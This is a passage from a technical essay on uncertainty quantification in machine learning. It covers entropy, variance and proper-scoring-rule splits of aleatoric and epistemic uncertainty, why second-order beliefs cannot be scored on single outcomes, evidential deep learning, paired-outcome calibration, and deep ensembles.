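Real networks can do worse. When Wimmer and colleagues increased the training data from 1% of the CIFAR10 photographs to all of them, their ensemble's total uncertainty fell by 0.82, but the mutual-information term at 1% was only 0.23. Bickford-Smith and colleagues observe that in results like these, assuming that all of the uncertainty would disappear would have been more accurate than using the mutual-information term to predict the drop.

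### A poor estimate that picks good examples

In the experiments that Bickford-Smith and colleagues report, total entropy usually predicted the long-run fall in entropy better than mutual information did, but mutual information was the better guide to which examples to label. This is puzzling because, if mutual information were useful in active learning because it predicts that fall, total entropy should be the better guide whenever it predicts the fall better.

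Their explanation is that active learning looks only a short way ahead. The algorithm picks a few examples, retrains and picks again, so it needs to estimate how much it will learn from the next label, and mutual information estimates that fairly well. A simpler reason may be that an algorithm that follows total entropy will keep requesting tosses of a coin already known to be fair, whereas mutual information gives those tosses no value.

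More recent evidence is less favourable to mutual information. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many methods on two tabular data sets and on CIFAR10. Choosing examples by total uncertainty consistently beat choosing them by epistemic uncertainty on the tabular data, and did at least as well on CIFAR10. They suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between two classes, where labels are especially useful for locating it. They also note that a method for choosing examples can only be as good as its estimates, so poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty may be at fault, rather than the idea of using it. In both cases, success in active learning is weak evidence that a formula measures ignorance correctly.

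### Splitting the variance

Squared error gives its own version of the split. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and let *θ* be the unknown bias. The *law of total variance* states that

Var(*Y*) = E[*θ*(1 − *θ*)] + Var(*θ*)

The first term on the right is the variance that would remain, on average, if the learner knew the bias. The second is the variance of its belief about the bias. For coin B, whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, the total variance of 1/4 divides into 1/6 aleatoric and 1/12 epistemic. For coin C, which has two heads or two tails, the whole 1/4 is epistemic.

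A problem with more than two outcomes has no obvious single variance, because categories such as "cat" and "truck" have no natural numbering. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question. They apply the law to each question and add the results if they want a single number.

The separate numbers can be more useful than their sum. Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble to recognise three cancers in medical scans. For one image that showed several tumours, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was negligible for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. They suggest that a doctor could then annotate more examples of only those two diseases, whereas a single overall number would not show that melanoma could be left out.

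The variance measure also avoids Wimmer and colleagues' objection about shifting a belief sideways. In some applications, though, choosing variance over mutual information makes little difference. Sale and colleagues trained five networks on pictures of clothing and tested whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for handwritten digits, which the networks had never seen. When one picture of each kind was picked at random, the digit had the higher uncertainty 88% of the time by variance and 90% by mutual information.

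### The general split

Entropy and variance are two members of a larger family. A *proper scoring rule* is a loss on forecasts whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports its true belief. It is *strictly* proper if every other report does worse. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, as its 2024 proposal puts it in outline, divides the expected loss of any forecast into an unavoidable part and an excess caused by imperfect knowledge. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, apply this to a learner with a second-order belief:

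- The total uncertainty is the expected loss of the learner's averaged prediction.
- The aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss if the learner finds out the true first-order distribution before it predicts.
- The epistemic uncertainty is the difference, which is how much the learner expects to gain from finding out.

Logarithmic loss recovers the entropy split. The *Brier score*, the sum of squared errors over all labels, gives the same result as summing the variances label by label. The zero-one loss, which is proper but not strictly proper, gives a measure that Hofman and colleagues believe is new to machine learning. Its epistemic term is zero whenever all the candidate distributions have the same most likely outcome, even if they assign it different probabilities.

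This is how much of the uncertainty about each coin is epistemic under the three losses:

| Loss | Coin A (known to be fair) | Coin B (any bias) | Coin C (two heads or two tails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0% | 28% | 100% |
| Squared error | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Zero-one | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The losses agree about coins A and C. For coin C, the agreement follows from a general result. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) notes that if every candidate makes the outcome certain, all the uncertainty is epistemic under both logarithmic loss and the Brier score. But most real beliefs resemble the one about coin B, where the epistemic share depends on the loss.

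The general split answers one complaint about the entropy split, that its two parts have no reason to add up to a total. They add up because the epistemic part is a difference between two expected losses, like Xu and Raginsky's minimum excess risk. Statisticians call such a difference an expected *regret*. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives mutual information as the expected regret for logarithmic loss and the variance of the belief as the expected regret for squared error.

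Changing the loss doesn't answer the objection that the aleatoric term is only a guess about chance. After ten heads in a row from a two-headed coin, the split under squared error still attributes 92% of the uncertainty to chance (0.071 out of 0.076). *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* identifies cases that avoid the problem. If a learner is fitting a curve and already knows how the noise behaves, the unavoidable loss is the same for every candidate curve, so data can't change the aleatoric term. This is rarely true in classification, because the candidates usually differ in how predictable they make the label.

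Hofman and colleagues argue that no measure is best for every purpose. When a classifier may decline to answer, they find that the measure should ideally come from the loss used to judge the answers it gives. In their experiments, mutual information was best for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the epistemic term from the zero-one loss was best for active learning. The result about declining to answer fits the theory well. The other two are useful, but they come from trying several measures and don't show that anyone could have worked out the right one in advance.

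### Subjective risk

Alamri and colleagues derive the same terms in another way, which they think adds the outside check that is missing from a learner's own estimate. They suppose that the outcomes come from the learner's model, and they score a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. The average score, the expected *subjective risk*, has three parts:

expected subjective risk = bias + epistemic term + aleatoric term

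The last two are the terms of the general split. The bias measures how far the learner's average prediction is from the truth, so nobody can calculate it without knowing the truth.

Under logarithmic loss, the bias can also be a poor guide to whether to trust a learner. After ten heads from the two-headed coin, the learner gives tails a probability of 1/12. The true probability is zero, so the forecaster's penalty for tails is infinite, and so is the bias. The bias would still be infinite after a million heads, when the learner's prediction would be almost perfect. Alamri and colleagues want a measure that penalizes belief in impossible outcomes, but this one penalizes any learner careful enough never to rule anything out. Under squared error, the bias after ten heads is only 0.007.

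Their framework also shows that a term's label can change while the loss stays the same. Take the five models from the previous section that gave heads probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. If an engineer plans to use one at random, the models' disagreement of 0.26 bits counts as epistemic. If the engineer plans to use their average as a single model, the disagreement becomes part of that model's entropy, which people conventionally call aleatoric. Alamri and colleagues conclude that no formula is epistemic in itself. That seems right, but relabeling the 0.26 bits doesn't make them irreducible, because more data might bring the five models closer together however the engineer uses them.

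### Two beliefs about failure

The choice of loss can even reverse the ranking of two beliefs. Suppose an engineer is unsure how likely each of two machines is to fail on its next run. Belief 1 is that the first machine's probability of failure is either 0 or 0.02, and belief 2 is that the second machine's is either 0.45 or 0.55. In each case the engineer thinks the two values are equally likely.

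For belief 1, the average probability of failure is 0.01. The entropy at 0.01 is 0.0560 nats, and the entropies at 0 and 0.02 average 0.0490, so the mutual information is 0.0070. For belief 2, the entropy at the average probability is 0.6931, and both candidates have an entropy of 0.6881, so the mutual information is 0.0050. The variance is the square of the distance from each candidate to the average, which is 0.01² for belief 1 and 0.05² for belief 2.

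| Loss | Belief 1: total | Belief 1: epistemic | Belief 2: total | Belief 2: epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (nats) | 0.0560 | **0.0070** | 0.6931 | 0.0050 |
| Squared error | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.2500 | **0.0025** |
| Zero-one | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.5000 | **0.0500** |

Mutual information is higher for belief 1, but variance is 25 times as large for belief 2. Under the zero-one loss, belief 1 has no epistemic uncertainty, because the engineer would predict "no failure" whichever probability is right.

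The reason is the shape of the loss. If you plot the best achievable loss against the probability of failure, you get an arch, and the epistemic term is the height of the arch at the average probability minus its average height at the candidates. The same spread of candidates gives a larger epistemic term where the arch bends more sharply. The arch for squared error bends equally everywhere, but the arch for logarithmic loss bends more sharply near 0 and 1. It bends about 25 times as sharply at 0.01 as at 0.5, which almost exactly cancels the difference in variance. Belief 1 has the larger epistemic term because the arch bends even more sharply between 0.01 and 0.

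Alamri and colleagues think mutual information succeeds partly because of this sensitivity near 0 and 1, which lets it detect small amounts of belief in outcomes that may be impossible. The sensitivity also reflects how easy it is to learn which candidate is right, as with the two pairs of experts in the previous section. If the engineer watches 100 runs of each machine and then guesses which candidate is right, the guess will be correct about 93% of the time for belief 1 and about 84% for belief 2.

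But someone predicting the number of failures in the next 1,000 runs would care more about belief 2, because its two candidates differ by 100 expected failures, while those in belief 1 differ by 20. Neither ranking is wrong, so an engineer choosing which machine to test first has to decide what the test is for.

### Two agents with one belief

The drawback of deriving uncertainty from the loss is that epistemic uncertainty no longer depends only on what an agent knows. Suppose two operators each own a copy of the first machine and hold belief 1 about it. A failure would cost either of them $1 million. Each can prevent that loss by renting a backup, which costs the first operator $15,000 and the second $50,000.

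Neither operator rents a backup, because the expected cost of a failure is only $10,000, which is the total uncertainty for both. If the first operator knew the true probability, it would rent the backup at 0.02 but not at 0, for an average cost of $7,500. Its epistemic uncertainty is therefore $2,500, which is also the most it should pay for a test that would reveal the true probability. The second operator wouldn't rent the backup even at 0.02, so the test is worth nothing to it and its epistemic uncertainty is zero.

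Both figures are correct as guides to action. The second operator has no use for knowing whether its machine can fail, but it knows as little about this as the first operator does, so it would be misleading to say that it has no epistemic uncertainty in the ordinary sense.

This matters most when the person who reports the uncertainty doesn't make the decision. A manufacturer that publishes one figure for all its customers chooses a loss on their behalf, whether or not it realises this. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) makes the same point about experimenters. When they choose an uncertainty measure directly, as they often do, they implicitly specify a set of decision problems and assume that whoever acts on the results will take the best action for one of them. The mutual information, 0.0070 nats, isn't the figure either operator needs. The manufacturer would do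 better to publish the belief itself, the two probabilities and their weights, and let each operator work out what the missing knowledge is worth.

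## Why second-order beliefs cannot be scored on single outcomes

A manufacturer that publishes its belief about a machine's probability of failure may be tempted to sound better informed than it is. Its customers would want to pay it according to a score that is best, on average, when it reports its belief honestly. Machine learning researchers want such a score for training networks. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, so a loss that was lowest, on average, for honest second-order beliefs would train the network to report its own ignorance. Such losses exist for ordinary forecasts, but no loss that compares a second-order belief with a single outcome has this property.

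### How a score can reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 70%, and count rain as 1 and dry weather as 0. If the loss is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42, but a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.30, so the forecaster should exaggerate. If the loss is the square of the difference, the honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.21, and the exaggerated one still has 0.30. Squared error, unlike absolute error, is a proper scoring rule because an honest forecast always minimizes the expected loss.

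The same property makes squared error useful for training. Suppose a thousand days look alike to a network, and it rained on 700 of them. The data record only whether it rained each day, but the forecast with the lowest average squared error on those days is 0.7. A similar loss for second-order beliefs would have to extract them from data that also contain only outcomes.

### Only the mean matters

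Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, define what such a loss would have to do. Let *Q* be the learner's second-order belief, let *R* be the belief it reports, and let *L*(*R*, *y*) be its loss if the outcome is *y*. Its expected loss is

*S*(*R*, *Q*) = E over *θ* from *Q* of (E over *Y* from *θ* of *L*(*R*, *Y*))

The score is proper if *S*(*R*, *Q*) is never lower than *S*(*Q*, *Q*), and strictly proper if *S*(*R*, *Q*) is higher than *S*(*Q*, *Q*) for every *R* other than *Q*.

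For a coin with bias *θ*, the core of the problem takes two lines:

*S*(*R*, *Q*) = E[*θ* *L*(*R*, heads) + (1 − *θ*) *L*(*R*, tails)]

= *m* *L*(*R*, heads) + (1 − *m*) *L*(*R*, tails)

where *m* is the mean of *θ* under *Q*. Nothing else about the belief appears in the second line. The mean is 1/2 for coin A (known to be fair), coin B (any bias equally likely) and coin C (two heads or two tails), so whatever report is best for a learner facing one of them is best for all three. No strictly proper second-order score exists, however cleverly someone designs the loss.

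A score can still be proper in the weak sense. If the loss is the squared error of the report's mean, no report has a lower expected loss than the learner's actual belief. But any other belief with the same mean does equally well. For coin A, which is known to be fair, a learner can report the belief about coin B or C instead and get the same score.

Bengs and colleagues state a stronger theorem. For outcomes that fall into categories, they claim that a second-order score can't even be weakly proper if its loss has either of these properties:

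- The loss is almost continuous in the report, and one report has a lower loss than another on a given outcome exactly when its mean gives that outcome a higher probability.
- There is an outcome on which one report has a lower loss than another although its mean gives that outcome a lower probability. In addition, the extra loss it would suffer if a different outcome occurred, summed over the other outcomes, is no larger.

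The part about the first property is wrong as stated. For a coin, the squared error of the mean has that property and is still weakly proper. The proof needs a belief whose mean lies below a certain bound, but for squared error that bound is always half the mean, so no such belief exists. The parallel theorem for numerical outcomes has the same flaw. The second property is a real obstacle. For a coin, it implies that one report has a lower loss than another whichever way the coin lands, so no sensible learner would give the worse report, even if it were true.

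The error doesn't affect their main conclusion, which concerns strictly proper scores. They attribute the difficulty to a missing level of observation. First-order forecasts are scored on outcomes, so second-order beliefs should be scored on probabilities, which nobody observes.

### Evidential deep learning

This matters in practice because a family of methods called *evidential deep learning* trains networks on second-order losses. For a yes-or-no question, the network outputs two positive numbers, *α* and *β*, which define a *Beta distribution* over the probability of "yes". If both numbers are 1, this is the uniform belief about coin B. Otherwise it is the belief that a learner with a uniform prior would hold after seeing *α* − 1 heads and *β* − 1 tails. The sum of the two numbers therefore represents how much evidence the network's output implies. These methods are attractive because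 they are fast. One run of one network gives both a prediction and an estimate of ignorance.

The usual loss has two terms. The *fit term* takes an ordinary loss, such as squared error, and averages it over the reported belief. For squared error the average is

E[(*θ* − *y*)²] = (*m* − *y*)² + Var(*θ*)

where *m* and Var(*θ*) now describe the report. Any spread in the report adds to the loss, whatever the outcome. Here is the expected loss on one toss for a learner facing any of the three coins:

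| Report | Squared error of the mean | Average squared error | Average logarithmic loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief about coin A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| The belief about coin B | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.44 |
| The belief about coin C | 0.25 | 0.50 | infinite |

A learner that knows nothing about coin B scores best by claiming to be certain that the coin is fair. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) prove in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* that, with the fit term alone, the best report always puts all its probability on a single point, even after very few tosses.

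Designers prevent this with a *regularizer*, a second term that penalizes reports that differ from the uniform belief. The penalty is usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence multiplied by a weight *λ*. The reported ignorance is then a compromise between the two terms, determined by *λ*.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out the result exactly. They show that several losses, which their inventors had justified in quite different ways, are mathematically equivalent. When the fit term is logarithmic, a sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data settles on

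*α* = 1 + *p*/*λ* and *β* = 1 + (1 − *p*)/*λ*

where *p* is the true probability of "yes". The network learns *p* correctly, so its predictions can be good. But the evidence it claims is always 1/*λ* observations. For a fair coin:

| Weight *λ* | Evidence the network claims | Standard deviation of the reported bias | Aleatoric term (bits) | Epistemic term (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half a head and half a tail | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
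| 0.1 | 5 heads and 5 tails | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 50 heads and 50 tails | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The same formula holds for a limited number of tosses of one coin if the observed fraction of heads replaces *p*. Five heads in ten tosses therefore produce the same report as 5,000 heads in 10,000.

Bayes' rule can be written as a very similar minimisation, but it avoids this because it adds up the logarithmic losses on all the data and adds the penalty only once. Evidential methods add the penalty for every example, so it grows in proportion to the data. For a single coin tossed *N* times, setting the penalty's weight *λ* to 1/*N* would give exactly the Bayesian answer. Bengs and colleagues consider lowering *λ* as data accumulate, but object that someone outside the learner would then be controlling its uncertainty. There is also no single right value of *N* for a network, because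 it may have seen thousands of photographs relevant to a picture of a labrador and only three relevant to a picture of an otterhound.

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues introduced a version for numerical outcomes in *Deep Evidential Regression* (2020). Their network outputs four numbers that describe a belief about the mean and variance of a bell curve, and their regularizer multiplies the size of each error by the amount of evidence those numbers represent. Bengs and colleagues show that when the learner is certain, this loss also gives a better score to a vaguer report than to one that matches the learner's actual belief.

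### What the experiments found

A simulation in the 2022 paper is less damaging than it looks. Bengs and colleagues generated up to 100,000 coin tosses, found the second-order belief with the lowest loss, and measured its entropy after dividing the possible biases into 1,000 bins. With a weight of 10 and 100,000 tosses of a fair coin, the entropy was 4.87 bits out of a possible 9.97, which they describe as still far from certainty. But a belief spread evenly over just 29 bins, or about 3% of the range, has about the same entropy.

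The entropy also fell steadily as the number of tosses grew, and it depended almost entirely on the ratio of tosses to weight. It was 6.53 bits both after 100 tosses with a weight of 0.1 and after 10,000 tosses with a weight of 10. The Bayesian calculation behaves the same way, so the simulation appears to have applied the penalty once for the whole sample rather than once per toss.

Two of the paper's three theorems also had faulty proofs. Shen and colleagues found that the proofs set the entropy of a belief concentrated on one point to zero, when for a continuous quantity such as a bias it is minus infinity. Any positive weight therefore makes the penalty on a single point infinite, so the theorem on very small weights is false. The other theorem was that too large a weight leaves some uncertainty after unlimited data. A stronger version holds, since Shen and colleagues' formula implies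 that every positive weight leaves some uncertainty.

The evidence from real networks is clearer. Shen and colleagues trained evidential models on increasingly large samples and measured the mutual-information term on separate test cases. Accuracy improved as the data grew, but the term stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate, which is supposed to describe the data, changed with *λ*. Young's example showed that a flat epistemic estimate can be correct in a region with no training data, but these test cases came from the same source as the training data.

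Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) use a different standard in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* Suppose you could collect many fresh training sets of the same size and train an ordinary network on each. They call the spread of the networks' predictions at a given input the *reference distribution*, and argue that a second-order learner should report something close to it.

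They tested this on a yes-or-no problem with one input, where the true probability followed a sine curve between 0.5 and 0.9. They drew 100 training sets to approximate the reference distribution. Without a regularizer, networks trained on the fit term described above showed almost no uncertainty. Setting *λ* to 0.01 increased the uncertainty, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially at inputs with no training data. Varying *λ* from 0 to 0.5 didn't noticeably help.

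They also tested a loss that scores only the mean of the reported belief. As the argument implies, many reports fit the data equally well under this loss. Forty networks trained on the same 1,000 examples, but with different random starting weights, gave widely varying values of *α* and *β*.

The reference distribution is a questionable standard for ignorance, however. Ten tosses of a two-headed coin always give ten heads. If the ordinary model predicts the observed fraction of heads, it predicts heads with certainty after every fresh training set, so the reference distribution has no spread. A learner with a uniform prior would still give tails a probability of 1/12. Jürgens and colleagues say that the reference shouldn't necessarily be treated as the true epistemic uncertainty. Their general theorem is also fairly weak, since it shows that some regularization weight gives the wrong answer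 for some input but leaves open whether a better weight exists. Their most useful idea is to describe the regularizer as an "uncertainty budget", in which the weight fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples and the network only distributes it.

That also explains why evidential methods can do well at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which requires only that those inputs get higher uncertainty than familiar ones. Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR10 photographs with weights from 0.0001 to 0.1, and smaller weights always improved detection. At 0.0001, the training target is equivalent to 10,000 observations' worth of evidence about each familiar photograph. That is an absurd measure of the evidence the network has, but it leaves plenty of room for unfamiliar photographs to be assigned less. They conclude that these methods are better understood as detectors than as measures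 of uncertainty.

Shen and colleagues also object that the impossibility result has limited applicability, because a network can be trained to reproduce a second-order distribution from another source. They train several models on random subsets of the data, then train a single network to reproduce the range of their predictions. This method performed almost best in their tests of detection and of declining to answer, though it required more computation. It is consistent with the theorem because the network's training target is a distribution rather than an outcome. However, the network's second-order distribution can only be as good as the spread of predictions it was trained to reproduce.

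### Two tosses of the same coin

The best reply to the impossibility result is to change what the score looks at. One toss can't distinguish the three coins, but two can, because the probability of two heads is 1/4 for coin A, 1/3 for coin B and 1/2 for coin C. If the learner has to forecast both tosses together, an ordinary proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy. This table gives the expected logarithmic loss in bits:

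| The learner's belief | Reports coin A | Reports coin B | Reports coin C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin A | **2** | 2.08 | infinite |
| Coin B | 2 | **1.92** | infinite |
| Coin C | 2 | 1.58 | **1** |

The lowest loss in each row is for the honest report. With one toss, every entry would be 1.

The improvement comes from the square in the probability of two heads, which is E[*θ*²]. Subtracting the square of the probability of one head gives

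E[*θ*²] − (E[*θ*])² = Var(*θ*)

For the three coins this is 0, 1/12 and 1/4, the same as the epistemic parts under squared error. A learner that forecasts pairs therefore reports its epistemic uncertainty without being asked for a second-order distribution.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. They collect two independent responses to each question and train a network to predict the first, and then the second after seeing the first. They compare this to letting a student peek at someone else's answer. An expert gains nothing from peeking, so the amount by which the network's prediction changes shows how much it didn't know. For a response *y*, they compute

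*V* = *p*(*y*) × (*p*(*y* after seeing *y*) − *p*(*y*))

For coin B, the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one head, so *V* is 1/2 × 1/6, or 1/12 again.

The method is meant for cases where a low probability is hard to interpret. For example, if you ask a chatbot for the 5,641st digit of π, any particular reply may be improbable because the chatbot doesn't know the digit or because there are many ways to phrase the answer. Seeing someone else's reply would help the chatbot a lot with the digit but only a little with the phrasing.

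Johnson and colleagues prove that forecasts of pairs are calibrated exactly when the corresponding means and variances are *second-order calibrated*. They group the inputs that the model treats as identical, and call the model second-order calibrated if it correctly reports the mean and variance of the true probabilities within each group. If a model can't tell a coin biased towards heads from one biased towards tails, it should predict 1/2 for both and report a positive variance.

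Paired measurements can catch an error that a posterior can miss. In the earlier example, a learner that could fit only straight lines to the parabola *y* = *x*² treated an average squared error of 0.089 as random noise. Two measurements at the same *x* would always agree. Their covariance would be the variance of *x*², which is also 0.089, so all of the supposed noise is variation the learner failed to model.

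Johnson and colleagues report that their estimates were more accurate than those of existing methods in experiments on ambiguous images, artificial language and navigation with incomplete information. For yes-or-no outcomes, they also show how to use a set of test pairs to put useful limits on the true probability, even if the model is badly calibrated and the form of that probability is unknown. Earlier work had proved this impossible with single outcomes.

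### What pairs leave out

Pairs of tosses determine only the mean and variance of a belief. Coin D has a bias of either 0.211 or 0.789, with equal probability. Its mean and variance are the same as coin B's, so every result of two tosses has the same probability for both coins. This is also true of three tosses, but with four, the probability of all heads is 0.200 for coin B and 0.194 for coin D. The epistemic term of the entropy split is 0.28 bits for coin B and 0.26 for coin D, so pairs can't determine that term exactly.

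*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the idea to *k* outcomes from the same source. Their joint distribution determines the first *k* *moments* of the belief, which are the averages of *θ*, *θ*² and so on up to *θ*^*k*. The paper proves that if the forecast for *k* yes-or-no outcomes is within a distance *ε* of the real distribution, the estimate of the *i*-th moment is wrong by at most *iε*/2. More outcomes therefore describe the belief in more detail, and with enough of them one can approximate the entropy split as closely as one likes.

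A more important limitation is that a network can't learn from pairs how much uncertainty should remain when it has seen few examples. Suppose it sees five pairs of tosses from one coin: one pair of heads, one pair of tails, and three pairs with one of each. After only these ten tosses, the forecast that fits the pairs best comes from being certain that the coin is fair, whereas a learner with a uniform prior would still have a standard deviation of 0.14 in its belief about the bias. A network can instead learn from a large number of pairs how much the sources it treats alike differ.

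Pairs of labels also don't help with kinds of input that never appear in training. In Young's example, pairs from region 0 would correctly show that there is nothing more to learn there, but they would give no information about the hidden bit in region 1.

Pairs of outcomes for the same case are available only in some settings. Two people can label the same photograph, two experts can answer the same question, and a simulator can run the same situation twice. But we can observe only once whether a particular patient develops a disease this year.

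A hospital could pair similar patients instead, but it would have to decide what counts as similar. In the earlier medical example, half of the patients test positive, and the disease rate is 90% among them and 10% among the rest. Suppose the learner sees only the symptom. If the hospital pairs patients who share the symptom, their outcomes are independent, and the pairs show no epistemic uncertainty. If it pairs patients who also share a test result, both are ill in 41% of pairs, and the variance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. The test result would remove this uncertainty, so whether it counts as chance or ignorance depends on how the hospital pairs patients.

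The same is true of photographs. Two people who label a blurry picture may disagree about whether it shows a cat or a dog, and a network trained on such labels will treat their disagreement as chance, even though there is a fact about which animal was photographed.

### Priors and sets of probabilities

A Bayesian can reply that the problem is artificial, because a learner that starts with a prior and applies Bayes' rule arrives at a second-order belief without any reward for reporting it. Bengs and colleagues come close to this view in both papers, suggesting that learning about one's own ignorance has to be Bayesian and needs a prior.

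This is right, but it moves the question to the prior, and a single outcome can't test a prior any better than it can test a report. A sequence of outcomes can test a prior. Suppose three learners forecast a coin one toss at a time, updating after each toss, and it lands heads ten times in a row. A learner that is certain the coin is fair loses 1 bit per toss, or 10 bits in total. A learner with the uniform prior forecasts 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on, and loses 3.5 bits. A learner that is certain the coin has either two heads or two tails loses 1 bit on the first toss and nothing afterwards. If there are five heads and five tails instead, the three learners lose 10 bits, 11.4 bits and infinitely many bits, respectively.

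These learners' ordinary forecasts revealed their second-order beliefs without a separate report, because a learner's second-order belief determines how quickly it learns. But the test works only if the tosses come from the same coin, and computing the forecasts exactly is practical for a coin but not for a large network.

Other researchers would have the learner report a set of probabilities, such as "between 0.4 and 0.6", instead of a second-order distribution. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* proposes an evaluation measure for such sets. The measure adds the distance between the set and the correct answer to a penalty for the set's imprecision, with an adjustable weight on the penalty.

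A simplified version for a coin shows that the weight causes the same trouble as in evidential learning. Let the report be an interval from *l* to *u*, and let the loss be the distance from the outcome (1 or 0) to the nearest end, plus *λ* times the width. If the learner's probability of heads is 1/2, its expected loss is

1/2 − (1/2 − *λ*)(*u* − *l*)

If *λ* is below 1/2, the best report is the whole range from 0 to 1. If *λ* is above 1/2, the best report is a single point. This holds for coins A, B and C, so a learner with conclusive evidence that the coin is fair and a learner with no evidence about it would both change their reports at the same weight. Such a measure can still help someone choose between classifiers if the weight reflects the actual burden of a vague answer, such as a doctor having to order another test.

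## Whether ensemble spread measures ignorance

Researchers can train several ordinary networks and treat their predictions as samples from a second-order belief, instead of training one network to report that belief. Each network learns a first-order forecast, which can be trained with a proper scoring rule. The researchers then use the disagreement among the networks to estimate ignorance, and whether this works depends on what causes the disagreement.

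### What differs between the members

Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the standard version, the *deep ensemble*, in 2017. Several networks of the same design are trained on the same data, each with different random starting weights and usually a different ordering of the examples. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the version for numerical outcomes, in which every network outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric estimate, and the variance of the means is the epistemic estimate. They call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard because they outperformed approximate Bayesian methods on several benchmarks, though the advantage narrows once the members are properly calibrated.

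Some researchers use the term "deep ensemble" more loosely. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) lists medical imaging studies that treat the models left over from cross-validation as a deep ensemble. Each model trains on a different part of the data, so their disagreement combines the effects of the data and the random seed.

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) distinguishes two sources of variation in a model's predictions. *Procedural* variation comes from the starting weights, the order of the data and other random choices in training. *Data* variation comes from which training examples happened to be sampled. The members of a deep ensemble share one training set, so their spread contains only procedural variation.

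To measure what this leaves out, Jiménez and his co-authors generated 20 training sets from a known curve and trained 10 networks on each. A deep ensemble of 10 networks underestimated the resulting variance, as did ensembles trained on resampled versions of one data set.

### When every member finds the same answer

Young proves two theorems about ensemble spread, for opposite kinds of training. The first covers training that has a single best answer. It makes three assumptions:

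- The networks can represent the best predictor, and no other predictor has an equally low expected loss.
- With enough training, almost every random seed leads to a network close to that predictor.
- The measure of spread is bounded, changes smoothly with the predictions and is zero when all members agree.

The spread therefore goes to zero as training continues, however many members the ensemble has. But the learner's ignorance depends only on the problem and the data, so further training does not change it.

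Young tested this on the noisy version of the two-region example, where labels in region 1 match a hidden bit 90% of the time. Each network trained on a long series of tasks, each with a new hidden bit. The network received 12 uninformative labels from region 0 and had to predict a label in region 1. The true mutual information was always 0.3681 nats, but the estimate from ensembles of eight small networks, averaged over ten repetitions, fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

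Every member had learned to predict 1/2, which is the best possible forecast. In a set of true samples from the posterior, half the members would predict 0.9 and half 0.1, and their disagreement would give the correct 0.3681. Training removes that disagreement because each network minimizes its logarithmic loss by averaging over the two possibilities by itself.

The theorem applies to networks that learn from many related problems and then make predictions for a new one from the data in their input, which isn't how people usually train a deep ensemble. For these networks, the result is close to inevitable, because comparing several copies of a correct average can't reveal what went into it. Information about ignorance has to come from elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues, for example, use the change in a prediction after the network receives another response.

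### When the data leave the answer open

Young's second theorem is closer to ordinary practice, in which networks train on one data set and have enough weights to fit it in many ways. It covers linear models that have more weights than training examples and are trained on labels without noise. Each ensemble member starts from random weights with standard deviation *α*, and gradient descent adjusts them until the model fits the data perfectly.

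Suppose the only training example has features (1, 0) and label 3. Training sets every member's first weight to 3. The example contains no information about the second weight, so gradient descent never changes it from its random starting value. For a query with features (1, 2), each member predicts 3 plus twice that starting value, so the variance of the predictions is 4*α*².

In general, one can divide a query *x* into a part that the training inputs span and a part at right angles to all of them. If *Px* is the second part, then

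spread = *α*² × ‖*Px*‖²

where ‖*Px*‖ is the length of *Px*. A Bayesian who thought that each true weight was drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *τ* would have a posterior variance of *τ*² × ‖*Px*‖². The spread is therefore wrong by a factor of (*α*/*τ*)². If *α* is 0.1 and *τ* is 1, the ensemble reports a variance of 0.04 for the query above, when the correct value is 4.

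Young checked the formula with 60 features, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 members, using starting scales from about 0.03 to 10, and found a median error of 1.9%. The spread equalled the Bayesian variance only where *α* equalled *τ*.

Young concludes that spread tracks the training procedure and that the true epistemic term appears in neither theorem's formula. That conclusion is too strong for the linear case. Both variances contain the same factor ‖*Px*‖², which measures how far the query goes beyond what the data determine. So although the scale of the spread is arbitrary, the ensemble ranks queries in the same order as the Bayesian does. An engineer who only needs to know which inputs are least familiar can use any *α* above zero.

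The ranking is correct only if the starting weights vary in the same proportions as the learner's prior. Suppose the data leave two weights undetermined, and the learner's prior standard deviation is 0.1 for the first and 10 for the second. If all starting weights have the same scale, the ensemble's variance is four times as large for the query (2, 0) as for the query (0, 1). The Bayesian variances are 0.04 and 100, so the ensemble's order is wrong too.

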